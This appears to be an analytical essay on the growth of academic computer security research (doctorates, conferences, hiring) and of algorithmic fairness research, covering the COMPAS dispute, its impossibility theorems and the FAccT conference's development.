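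Nobody seems to have repeated PITAC's count in 2010, so the result has to be estimated. CERIAS puts the number of security doctorates in the United States at roughly 30 to 50 a year between 1999 and 2010, which would mean 180 to 300 graduates from 2005 to 2010. If about a third took academic jobs, as computing graduates did in 2025, that makes 60 to 100 new academics. Doubling required about 250, plus replacements for anyone who left.

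New graduates could not have doubled the community in five years, even with better funding. A student who started a doctorate in the fall of 2005 because of the report would barely have finished by the deadline. If the community did double by then, most of the growth came from researchers who switched from other fields or trained abroad. That is possible, given how many people applied to Cyber Trust, but the doubling may also have come several years late.

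Computer security did eventually become a standard part of computer science departments. In the 2024 hiring season alone, departments advertised about 156 tenure-track posts in security, more than 60% of the number of specialists PITAC had estimated for the whole country.

### The conferences were there before the professors

Security already had most of its leading venues when Spafford told Congress that the field had almost no doctoral graduates. *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) covers about 13,000 papers published from 1980 to 2023 at the 11 conferences that a widely used ranking places in its top two grades for security. It excludes journals and cryptography conferences.

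Seven of the 11 conferences existed by 1993, including the four most prestigious: the IEEE symposium (1980), USENIX Security (1990), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS, 1993), and ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (1993). These four published just over half of the papers. Only three of the 11 started after 2000, and two of those were regional, for Asia (2006) and Europe (2016).

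An assistant professor of security in the late 1990s had several specialist conferences to publish in, even if some reviewers disliked experimental work, so a shortage of venues can't have been what held the field back. The conferences made hiring easier later, because by the time departments had posts to fill, security had selective conferences with track records that professors in other subjects could recognize. Demir and colleagues found that papers at the top-ranked conferences are also cited more, which helps in a tenure review. Part of that effect will be that the top conferences accept better papers.

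The subject also became much broader. Using software that groups papers by the similarity of their abstracts, Demir and colleagues found 5 topics in the 1980s and 100 by the end of the period. Some of this increase comes from the method, since a few dozen papers a year cannot form 100 groups, but the subject surely did broaden. Security in the 1980s was largely about keeping military secrets, and few computer scientists had any connection to that. A subject with 100 topics overlaps with nearly everything a department does, so more professors can take it up without abandoning what they know, and more can judge a candidate's work.

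Paper submissions have recently become a poor guide to how many people work in computer security. NDSS received 694 submissions for its 2024 meeting and 1,311 for 2025, which is more than the 889 NDSS papers that Demir and colleagues collected from all the years up to 2023. The number of security researchers cannot have nearly doubled in a year, because training one takes about five years. Authors may each be writing more papers, sending rejected ones to more conferences, or arriving from other subjects such as machine learning.

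Security research grew outside the United States too. The European conference on security research, ESORICS, dates from 1990, the same year as USENIX Security. Demir and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which China had overtaken the United States in the number of academic security papers.

### From ten doctorates a year to more than a hundred

CERIAS's rough estimates of the number of security doctorates awarded in the United States in each period show the change most clearly. Rob Morton, who completed a Purdue doctorate under Spafford in 2024, compiled them partly with an AI search tool, and Purdue corrected its own numbers using local records.

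| Period | Estimated US security doctorates per year |
|---|---|
| 1988–1998 | 5 to 10 |
| 1999–2010 | 30 to 50 |
| 2011 onward | 100 to 150 or more |

These add up to between 1,800 and 2,800 doctorates from 1988 to 2024, which roughly matches CERIAS's statement that universities have awarded a few thousand since the mid-1990s.

The middle row is hard to reconcile with the seven or so doctorates a year that Spafford reported in 2001 for 23 leading universities. Output may have been low at the start of the period and much higher by 2010. The two counts also differ in scope, because Morton included dissertations on privacy and cryptography, and cryptography had always been the stronger part of the subject. A narrower definition would lower the number in every row, though I doubt it would remove the upward trend.

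In the 1990s, security accounted for less than 1% of American computing doctorates. If universities now award 100 to 150 security doctorates a year, that is 7% to 11% of the 1,351 computer science doctorates CRA counted in 2025. The true share is a little lower, because CRA does not cover every department and some security doctorates come from other disciplines.

A few universities did much of the early training. Purdue may have produced between 20% and 35% of all American security doctorates in the 2000s, and graduates of the laboratory at Davis filled many of the first security posts at other universities. Security professors did eventually begin training the next generation of professors, and the training later spread to more universities. Georgia Tech and Northeastern University became the largest producers of security doctorates after 2010 by first hiring security professors aggressively.

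CERIAS also notes that universities such as MIT and Stanford now award doctorates for research on attacks against AI systems, such as altering an image slightly so that a program misclassifies it. Such a graduate counts as a security researcher or a machine learning researcher depending partly on which department is hiring.

### What departments advertised for

Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has counted advertised tenure-track searches in computer science nearly every year since the 2014–15 hiring season. For posts starting in 2015, he found advertisements from 223 institutions, and the three areas most in demand were security, big data, and systems and networking. The number of institutions rose to 267 for 2016, 394 for 2020 and 437 for 2023, when they were looking for close to 1,000 professors.

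By then, departments commonly wanted security faculty. In 2024 security was the second most sought area, at 18% of posts, behind AI and machine learning at 21%. Wills also broke the figures down by type of institution. Security came first at colleges whose highest computing degree is a bachelor's or a master's, and second, after AI, at public universities that award doctorates. At private universities that award doctorates, research on how people interact with computers came second.

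The market has since shrunk. *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, published by the recruitment site Academic Jobs, reports that 311 institutions advertised 588 posts for 2026, with security at 21% and AI at 29%. The site is repeating someone else's count, so these numbers deserve less trust than the earlier ones, but they are consistent with them: a fall from 865 posts to 588 is close to the one-third drop that the site reports. Multiplying the totals by the shares gives a rough idea of which subjects lost posts.

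| Area | Posts advertised for 2024 | Posts advertised for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, data mining and machine learning | About 182 | About 171 | −6% |
| Security | About 156 | About 123 | −21% |
| All other areas | About 528 | About 294 | −44% |
| Total | 865 | 588 | −32% |

So security's share rose even though the number of security posts fell by about a fifth. Security still did far better than most of computer science. When departments had to cut their searches, they cut the older subjects hardest and kept looking for security professors, as one would expect if they now consider security essential.

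For years, departments have sought more security professors than they managed to appoint, so the number of advertisements overstates hiring. This may be because too few people earn doctorates in the field. If a third of the 100 to 150 graduates a year stay in academia, that leaves 33 to 50 people, including those in postdocs and teaching jobs, for more than 120 advertised posts. The remaining posts go to people trained abroad, researchers from other fields and people from industry, or they stay empty. Someone with a new doctorate in security who wants to be a professor is in a much better position than their counterparts in most other areas of computing.

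### Federal money, students or employers?

CERIAS says that funding "exploded" after the NSA introduced its Centers of Academic Excellence. CERIAS has a stake in this account, since it traces the program to its own founder's testimony. The timing loosely fits, since doctorates rose several-fold in the decade when the federal programs began. But attacks also multiplied in that decade. PITAC cites a more than twentyfold rise in newly published software weaknesses between 1995 and 2004, and a worm in January 2003 that knocked out a major bank's cash machines. Employers wanted more security staff regardless of the NSF's programs.

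The hiring pattern is better evidence, and it suggests that the need for teachers mattered more than research grants. Colleges that award no doctorates win few federal research grants, yet security was their most wanted area in 2024. They were most likely hiring people to teach courses that students wanted because the courses led to jobs. If research grants had been the main cause, security should have done best at research universities, but it did worst at the private ones. The federal programs may still explain some of the hiring, because the Centers of Academic Excellence title and the Scholarship for Service both reward teaching, and a small college might hire a security professor partly to qualify for them.

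Rising enrollment also explains why departments had so many posts to fill. MarketWatch (2026) describes years of accelerating growth in computer science enrollment at large and small American campuses. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduate computer science enrollment rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024. The number of institutions advertising for computer science professors almost doubled over nearly the same period. A department hiring four people can give one post to security and still hire in other subjects, so the vote is much easier to win than when there is only one post.

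But demand from students and employers could not have produced the candidates. If the enrollment boom had arrived while universities were still awarding five or ten security doctorates a year, departments would have found almost nobody to hire. Somebody had to pay for doctoral students years before the faculty jobs existed. Companies preferred short projects with quick results, and Lilly's money soon ran out, which leaves the federal government as the main source of long-term funding in the United States. I think this is the strongest argument that federal money mattered. It paid to train researchers, and departments then hired them when student demand grew. We can't tell how much each contributed, because we know of no comparable country that had one without the other.

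Demand from both students and employers has now weakened. Enrollment at Tennessee fell by 17% in 2025. Carleton College in Minnesota had 73 seniors majoring in computer science in the fall of 2026 but only 34 juniors. US postings for cybersecurity jobs fell by 26% in 2026 to their lowest level in four years, with a particularly sharp drop for senior positions (Coker, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*).

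Departments wrote most of their advertisements for 2026 before that news from employers. If security's share of posts falls sharply over the next few hiring seasons, it will look as though departments had been following the job market all along. If its share holds steady while the total number of posts keeps shrinking, security has probably become a subject in which departments replace professors who leave.

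## How did fairness research get its own conference within a few years?

Fairness researchers held a one-day workshop in December 2014 and started their own conference in February 2018, expecting more than 450 people. Computer security's first symposium, in 1980, drew 46. Fairness researchers could move faster mainly because many of them already belonged to machine learning, a large field with its own meetings. A public dispute in 2016 about risk scores for criminal defendants also gave them a problem they could work on with algebra and public data.

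### Scattered work before 2016

Some of the earliest work came from three computer scientists in Pisa. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed in *Discrimination aware data mining* that deleting race or sex from a dataset does not guarantee decisions free of discrimination. Suppose a bank's program never sees an applicant's race but refuses everyone from one postcode. If most people there belong to a minority, the program's rule works much like one based on race. The researchers stated this connection formally and tested their approach on German credit records. Three years later, Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues (2011), most of them at European universities, proposed a joint research agenda for computer scientists and lawyers in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*.

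American theorists reached the subject separately. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, proposed that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances of each outcome. Most of the difficulty is in deciding who counts as similar. The paper, which appeared at a theory conference in 2012, thanked the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Aaron Roth and the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Tal Zarsky for discussions. All four took part in the fairness conference's 2019 meeting, as speakers, track chair or reviewer, so some of the conference's network existed seven years before its first meeting.

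Hardt and Solon Barocas organized the 2014 workshop, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The abstract, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as a response to a White House report on big data that called for more technical expertise to stop discrimination.

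The mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke on the closing panel and described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). In one talk, Michael Tschantz reported an experiment that he and Anupam Datta had run with fake Google users who differed only in gender. The "men" saw far more ads for coaching toward jobs paying over $200,000. O'Neil wrote that when she took up such questions in 2011, as far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about them. By then the Pisa group had been publishing for three years, which shows how scattered the research was.

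The organizers repeated the workshop at other machine learning and data mining conferences. These larger conferences provided a venue, an audience and a reputation.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, sold it to courts and prison systems across the United States. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the risk labels of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had labeled 44.9% of black defendants but only 23.5% of white defendants as higher-risk. Among those who were, it had labeled 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of black defendants as lower-risk.

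Northpointe rejected the analysis, replying that a high-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups because similar shares of the black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues also said in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and failed to show racial bias. By October, The Washington Post (2016) was describing the dispute as fundamentally an ethical one about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

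Both sides could be right about the numbers, and statisticians and computer scientists soon proved why. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) contains the simplest proof. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and group A has a higher rearrest rate than group B. In each group, a program flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

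| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged as high risk | 300 | 120 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| All people not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program misses the same share of future arrests. But someone who will not be rearrested is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. To lower group A's false alarm rate to 10% without changing how often a flag is correct, the program could flag only 125 people there, 75 of them correctly. It would then miss 425 of the 500 people who will be rearrested, or 85%.

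Chouldechova's formula covers every such case:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In this formula, p is the share of a group that is rearrested, v is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and m is the share of rearrested people whom the program did not flag. If v and m are the same in two groups and p differs, the false alarm rates must differ too. In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. That difference alone would make the false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica found a ratio of 1.9, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who were rearrested.

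Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They posted it four months after ProPublica's article. They considered three conditions:

- Among people in either group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% are rearrested.
- People who will be rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
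- People who will not be rearrested also have the same average score in both groups.

A few lines of algebra show why these conditions conflict. Within a group, let x be the average score of people who will be rearrested and y the average score of everyone else. Under the first condition, the group's average score equals its rearrest rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y is 0 and x is 1, which means perfect prediction. So all three conditions can hold only if the program never errs or the groups have equal rearrest rates. Kleinberg and his colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions approximately holds. A human judge who estimated probabilities would face the same limits.

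These proofs did not settle which kind of fairness a court should want. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one, and Chouldechova stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy but upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The state's public defender, however, presented the new research as support for challenging the scores in *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017).

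This was a good problem for theorists, though. They could ask which fairness criteria are compatible, how much accuracy is lost by meeting each one, and what happens when a criterion holds only approximately, and other theorists could check their answers. They needed no laboratory, and because ProPublica had released its data, they didn't need Northpointe's cooperation either. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness. Ten years after the investigation, theorists were still writing about what fairness criteria can and cannot detect, for example in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

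### From New York to Montréal

The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*) took place at New York University's law school on February 23 and 24, 2018. Benthall explains in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that the asterisk was a wildcard, meaning that the conference covered more than FAT/ML and similar workshops on subjects such as recommender systems. A press release from ACM FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, 6 tutorials and a selection committee of 46. PMLR's _Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency_ include _Gender Shades_, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of how accurately commercial software classifies different people's gender from their faces.

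In 2019 the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which also sponsors one of the four leading security conferences. This probably mattered a good deal to young researchers, because a tenure committee that had never heard of FAT* would recognize the ACM. More than 500 people came to Atlanta that year, and doctoral students had their own session for the first time, according to *Advancing our understanding of the impacts of algorithmic systems* by Luminate, a foundation that helped fund the conference.

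The Atlanta meeting had eight tracks, and law shared one with policy and critical analysis. For Barcelona in 2020, the organizers appointed separate selection committees for computer science, for the social sciences and humanities, and for law, according to the program of ACM FAT* (2020). Legal scholars could now judge legal papers, so acceptance probably meant more to a law school. Barcelona also had sessions for criticizing the field itself, with activists and others from outside universities. Mixing disciplines was still awkward. In *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, Shin (2020) welcomed the new tracks but complained that speakers had only eight minutes and that some computer scientists filled theirs with equations.

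The conference took the name FAccT immediately after the Barcelona meeting. Its 2022 meeting in Seoul reportedly had 181 papers. Most of the later figures below come from its program chairs, in ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) and *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). The attendance figure for Athens comes from an ACM press release, *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the* (2025).

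| Meeting | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2018 | – | 17 | Over 450 expected |
| Atlanta, 2019 | – | – | Over 500 |
| Barcelona, 2020 | – | 69 | – |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 725 | About 175 | – |
| Athens, 2025 | 812 | 218 | Over 500 expected |
| Montréal, 2026 | 985 | 325 | – |

Accepted papers grew nineteenfold between 2018 and 2026, but attendance may have grown very little. New York had about 26 expected attendees per paper, and Athens had two or three. The Athens attendance figure, "over 500", is only a lower bound, and people could also watch online. Still, the first meeting seems to have drawn mostly people curious about the subject, while researchers go to the later ones to publish. A publication venue is more useful to a department deciding whether to hire in fairness.

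The acceptance rate rose from 24.1% in 2024 to 33% in 2026, which is high for a leading computing conference. The rise is partly due to a new option to revise and resubmit a paper within a few weeks. Reviewers accepted 109 papers outright and another 216 after revision. The chairs also credit the quality of the submissions. But they had trouble finding enough reviewers. Submissions rose 21%, while the number of reviewers fell from almost 700 to 640.

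Fairness researchers also have other venues. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) names the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the one on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO). EAAMO has published the proceedings of its fifth meeting. Theorists have a smaller meeting, the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC).

### What the conference published and neglected

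*Four Years of FAccT*, by Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), is the fullest study of the conference's early years. They read and classified all 224 papers and extended abstracts from 2018 to 2021, used software to find common topics and clusters of citations, and surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organized for the conference.

About 69% of the papers dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency, 26% with accountability and 17% with long-term impact. A paper could fall into several of these categories. About 61% of the papers were broadly science or engineering, 30% came from the humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10% were legal. Work on law, social science, ethics and accountability became more common over the four years.

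Even so, machine learning dominated. Most papers on fairness compared outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or standards that industry could apply to itself, with little discussion of regulation or how to enforce it.

Researchers also often reused the same data. Of the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, about 14 used American income records, 13 used COMPAS and 8 used the German credit records that the Pisa group had used in 2008. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original real-world data. Public datasets had helped the field grow quickly because testing an idea on them took little time, but they also kept attention on a few familiar cases.

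The survey is weaker evidence than the classification of papers, because only 60 of the 918 people Laufer and colleagues emailed answered. Respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of having reviewers from different disciplines on the quality of peer review. They thought research on algorithms had high intellectual merit but less effect on the world.

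Several respondents complained about papers that improved a technology without asking whether anyone should use it, or that assumed American values. Others complained of open disdain for engineers. One contrasted people who accept incremental progress with people who think only revolutionary change counts. None of the 54 respondents who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian. Some objected to the influence of technology companies, and some thought joining the conference was risky for junior researchers.

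The 2026 program suggests that some of this has changed. Evaluation is now the largest area, with 115 of the 325 papers, followed by people's experiences of AI systems, with 78. Law and policy has 30, or about 9%, which is close to law's share in the first four years, though the categories differ. Legal scholars may prefer law journals, and the conference lets authors present a paper there and publish it elsewhere.

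### Why security took longer

The first fairness conference came three years and two months after the first FAT/ML workshop but ten years after the Pisa paper, so fairness moved a little more slowly than the usual comparison suggests. In security, the first symposium came fourteen years after the Pentagon's secure operating system project began. The two fields differed more in what happened next. Eight years after the first security symposium, less than 6% of attendees came from universities, whereas FAccT was receiving almost a thousand papers a year eight years after it began as FAT*. Fairness is still a smaller field than security, where NDSS alone received 1,311 submissions for 2025.

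Public events can explain some of the speed, but they can't have started the field. The workshop came 17 months before ProPublica's article on COMPAS, and its organizers were already responding to the White House report. The COMPAS dispute probably brought in more people and gave them a shared example. The Morris worm was at least as well known among computer scientists, but it did little for university research, partly because data on real attacks was hard to get. The COMPAS dispute came with public data and led directly to theorems, so fairness researchers, like cryptographers before them, could work from proofs.

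The machine learning community was probably more important than any single event. It supplied the workshops, the reviewers and an audience whose members could test a fairness method with tools they already had. Security researchers in 1980 had no comparable community and depended on military agencies. The mathematics of fairness was not enough by itself. Chouldechova points out that specialists in educational testing already accepted one of the main criteria in the COMPAS dispute as a standard. The new factor was a large and growing group of computer scientists who built the systems in question and could publish on their faults.

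The founders' jobs made it easy for them to start a conference. When FAT* opened, its general chair, Barocas, was an assistant professor at Cornell University, and its program co-chair Sorelle Friedler, who had spoken at the 2014 workshop, was an assistant professor at Haverford College. Neither had to wait for a university to create a post in fairness first. The sociologists Frickel and Gross would have expected more senior people to lead. Some senior people did take part, including Dwork, who had a paper in the first proceedings.

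Company laboratories also supplied organizers. ACM FAccT's list of 2019 committees has 23 track chairs, of whom four worked at Google or Microsoft and the rest at universities or a public research institute. But one of the two general chairs and one of the two program chairs came from Microsoft Research. Microsoft (2022) listed 17 accepted papers and nine steering committee members among its contributions that year, though some of those members also held university posts. Company researchers had salaries and time to organize a conference without first applying for a grant. The conference would probably still have happened without them, since professors held most of the other positions, but it might have started later or stayed smaller.

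## Where did fairness researchers find faculty posts and doctoral students?

Many of the people who built fairness research already held university posts in other subjects, so they could supervise students straight away. By 2022, some of the first students were becoming professors themselves. Universities also created a few posts for fairness, though far fewer than for security. There is no systematic count of fairness professors or doctorates, so the evidence comes from individual careers, job advertisements and conference records.

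### Where the founders went

According to the committee lists of ACM FAccT, eight people organized the 2014 workshop or served as general or program chair of the 2018 or 2019 conference. The table covers all of them except Fernando Diaz, who worked at Microsoft Research in Montréal in 2019. They led the field, so they probably found good jobs more easily than most fairness researchers.

| Person | Earlier field | Post in 2018–19 | Latest post |
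|---|---|---|---|
| Solon Barocas | Media and communication | Cornell, information science | Microsoft Research; adjunct at Cornell |
| Moritz Hardt | Theoretical computer science | Berkeley, computer science | Director at a Max Planck institute in Germany |
| Sorelle Friedler | Geometric algorithms | Haverford, computer science | Haverford, computer science |
| Christo Wilson | Spam and fake accounts | Northeastern, computer science | Northeastern, computer science |
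| Jamie Morgenstern | Auctions and fair division | Georgia Tech, computer science | University of Washington, computer science |
| danah boyd | Social media | Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society | Cornell, communication |
| Alexandra Chouldechova | Statistics | Carnegie Mellon, statistics and public policy | Microsoft Research |

Friedler's career shows how little a university has to do to gain a fairness researcher when someone switches from another field. Her 2011 thesis was about geometric algorithms for moving objects, according to Wikipedia's *Sorelle Friedler*. Her CV (Friedler, 2025) lists two years as a software engineer at Google, a visiting post at Haverford from 2012 and an assistant professorship there from July 2014. The professorship began five months before the workshop, so Haverford is very unlikely to have created it for fairness research.

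Christo Wilson wrote his thesis on spam and fake accounts in social networks, and became a full professor at Northeastern in 2024. Northeastern University's *Christo Wilson* lists auditing algorithms, online tracking, deceptive interfaces and antitrust investigations among his current interests. If he left, the department could look for a privacy researcher just as easily as for another researcher who audits algorithms.

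Barocas came closest to being hired to work on fairness. He joined Cornell's information science faculty in July 2017, seven months before the first conference, to work on the ethics of machine learning (Federalist Society profile). He has since become a senior principal researcher at Microsoft (Microsoft Research, *Solon Barocas*). Chouldechova also moved to Microsoft, initially on leave from Carnegie Mellon (University of Washington, *Alexandra Chouldechova*). In the other direction, boyd now holds a named chair in communication at Cornell (World Economic Forum, *danah boyd*).

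Two of the six founders who had been professors in 2018–19 left for companies. Across computing, only a small share of departing professors go to industry. Six people are too few for a proper comparison, but Microsoft was unusual in having a whole group working on fairness. One Microsoft Research staff list has 12 members, only one of them a postdoc. Few universities probably had that many fairness researchers in one place.

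### Professors who took up fairness

Many established professors joined the field without changing jobs. According to the affiliations that ACM FAccT lists, 13 of the 15 track chairs and 30 of the 46 selection committee members at the 2018 conference worked at universities. They included Michael Kearns, a learning theorist at the University of Pennsylvania; his colleague Aaron Roth, who works on privacy; and Arvind Narayanan, a privacy researcher at Princeton. The conference had a joint track for theory and security.

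Privacy theorists could move into fairness research especially easily. One of their main tools, differential privacy, guarantees that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. The rule in *Fairness Through Awareness*, that similar people should have similar chances, has much the same form, so someone who could prove theorems about differential privacy could soon prove them about this kind of fairness.

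Morgenstern moved into fairness from a neighbouring part of theory. As a doctoral student she studied auctions and ways of dividing goods so that nobody envies anyone else's share, according to the Simons Foundation's *Jamie Morgenstern, B.S*. Kearns, Roth and the economist Rakesh Vohra then hosted her as a fellow at Pennsylvania, according to her website, before Georgia Tech hired her. So professors who had moved into fairness could also help younger theorists do the same.

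Legal scholars took up fairness in much the same way. Ryan Calo, who ran the 2018 track on law, policy and social science with boyd, was already a law professor at the University of Washington and could write about fairness in that post.

### The first students

Manish Raghavan started a doctorate in computer science at Cornell in 2016 under Jon Kleinberg. That year he, Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved one of the impossibility results that followed the COMPAS dispute. Raghavan (2022) also lists two years as a visiting researcher at Facebook, a postdoc at Harvard, and an assistant professorship at MIT from August 2022. His dissertation won the ACM's 2021 Doctoral Dissertation Award, which any computer science department would recognize.

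Amanda Coston belongs to the next academic generation. According to her CV, she did a joint doctorate in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon from 2017 to 2023, supervised by Chouldechova and the statistician Edward Kennedy. Mullainathan was on her committee. After a year as a postdoc at Microsoft Research, she joined Berkeley's statistics department in 2024.

Raghavan took six years to get from the start of a doctorate to a professorship, and Coston took seven. At that pace, a student who read ProPublica's article in May 2016 and started a doctorate the following year would have been looking for a faculty job in about 2023. Students inspired by the Morris worm in 1988 had few professors to supervise them, but by 2016 eminent theorists were already interested in fairness and had students to work with.

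Other early students took different routes:

- Rediet Abebe earned a computer science doctorate at Cornell and was an assistant professor at Berkeley by 2022, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Rediet Abebe*. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Rediet Abebe* now lists her as a principal investigator in Germany.
- Allison Koenecke trained in computational mathematics at Stanford and was a Microsoft postdoc when Cornell's information science department hired her, according to WiDS's *Researching algorithmic fairness and causal inference in public health with Allison Koenecke* (2021).
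- Hoda Heidari was at ETH Zurich in 2019. Two years later she was an assistant professor in two units at Carnegie Mellon, machine learning and software research, according to ExpertFile's *Hoda Heidari*.
- Asia Biega took her doctorate at two Max Planck institutes and worked in Microsoft's fairness group in Montréal. Biega now has a tenure-track post at a third Max Planck institute, where she leads a group on responsible computing.

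Carnegie Mellon's joint program also admitted Maria De-Arteaga, another member of the 2019 selection committee, according to the University of Illinois' *Maria De-Arteaga*. A joint degree like this gives students supervisors in both subjects and makes it easier for them to apply to more than one kind of department.

Several of these people needed a job between their doctorate and their first professorship. Research centers at Princeton, Pennsylvania and Harvard employed Barocas, Morgenstern and Raghavan, and Microsoft employed Barocas, Koenecke, Coston and Biega. Security researchers had worried that companies would keep any graduate they hired. In these cases, working at Microsoft was more like training for a professorship, probably because Microsoft let its researchers publish and the fairness conference accepted their papers.

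These people all became professors, so their careers can't show how many fairness graduates joined companies permanently. If fairness graduates went to industry at the same rate as computing graduates did in 2025, about six in ten did so. The share may be lower, because many of them study law, philosophy or sociology, and companies recruit fewer doctoral graduates from those fields.

### Students at the conference

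ACM FAccT held its first session for doctoral students, lasting three hours, in 2019. It invited students who had settled on a thesis but still had significant research to do, and offered them feedback, career advice and contact with other students. By 2026 the event was open to anyone taking a final degree in their field, including law and fine arts students, and ACM FAccT gave participants priority for travel money.

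The chairs published the names and universities of the students they had accepted for 2022. The ACM FAccT list has 110 people, with 39 at American universities and 61 at European ones. Cornell had eight, more than any other university, and Michigan had six. Stockholm, Amsterdam and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel had four each, more than Carnegie Mellon or MIT. Fairness training was clearly international by then, although most of the well-documented careers are American.

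If the 39 American students finished over three or four years, they would earn 10 to 13 doctorates a year, slightly more than American universities awarded in security in the mid-1990s. The comparison is rough, because many fairness students probably did not attend, and some of those who did were mainly working on something else.

### Posts that universities created

MIT announced the largest expansion. In an October 2018 letter, its president described a $1 billion commitment to a new college of computing with 50 new faculty positions (MIT, 2018). Half the positions were to be in computer science and AI, and the other half were to be shared with other departments. Someone in a shared post belongs both to a department such as philosophy and to either electrical engineering and computer science or MIT's institute for data and society.

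Fairness was a small part of the plan. MIT's leaders chose six areas for the shared posts from 29 departmental proposals, according to MIT Climate's *Six strategic areas identified for shared faculty hiring in computing* (2020). One area, on the social, economic and ethical implications of computing, included the "fairness, and transparency of algorithms" alongside topics such as political campaigns and the future of work. Two of the first five searches were in this area, one in philosophy and one in the business school.

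Seven years after the announcement, MIT had filled 20 of the 25 shared posts, according to MIT SHASS's *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025*. At least two of the 20, Raghavan and Brian Hedden, work on algorithmic fairness. Raghavan's main department is the business school, and Hedden is a philosopher who has also written on political polarization and legal proof. The economist Lindsey Raymond, whom MIT welcomed in 2026, probably filled the 21st post.

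It is harder to say how many of the full 50 new positions MIT has filled. The college had hired 50 people by June 2024, but they took a mix of new and existing positions (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2024), so some of them replaced professors who had left.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison created a post for fairness more directly. Its computer science department advertised a post for August 2023, open to applicants at every rank who study "algorithmic fairness, transparency, and accountability" (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2023). This was one of three linked posts in the ethics of computing. The others involved the information school, philosophy and a center for science and technology studies. Candidates had to apply for each post separately and show that they could work with the rest of the group.

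Carnegie Mellon advertised a joint post in philosophy and computer science, starting in fall 2022. The university wanted someone who applied ethical theory to machine learning, and it gave algorithmic fairness as one example, according to All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech roles in Academia*.

In Germany, the Max Planck Society appointed Hardt in 2021 to found a department of Social Foundations of Computation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*. A Max Planck director can hire a group around the subject without asking computer scientists in other areas to vote for each post. But the department depends heavily on one person, so a successor might take it in another direction.

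### How often advertisements name fairness

No published series tracks the number of advertisements for fairness posts over time. Two undated snapshots of computer science posts from AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings* give some sense of scale. In one, two labels for fairness had one post each, compared with four under "Cybersecurity", six under "Artificial Intelligence" and 14 under "All areas". In the other, the same two fairness labels had two posts each and cybersecurity had six. One advertisement can carry several labels, so these counts may include some posts twice.

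A department can hire a fairness researcher without advertising for one, for example through one of the 14 posts open to all areas. It can also advertise a post and fail to fill it. *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2019* (Wills, 2019) surveyed 147 institutions and found that only 56% hired at least as many professors as they had wanted. A count of advertisements, if someone made one, would therefore be a poor measure of fairness hiring.

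### Did ethics courses create jobs?

Computer science departments greatly expanded their ethics teaching in the late 2010s. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites a crowdsourced list of more than 300 technology ethics courses and says that mainstream computer scientists had largely ignored the subject a few years earlier.

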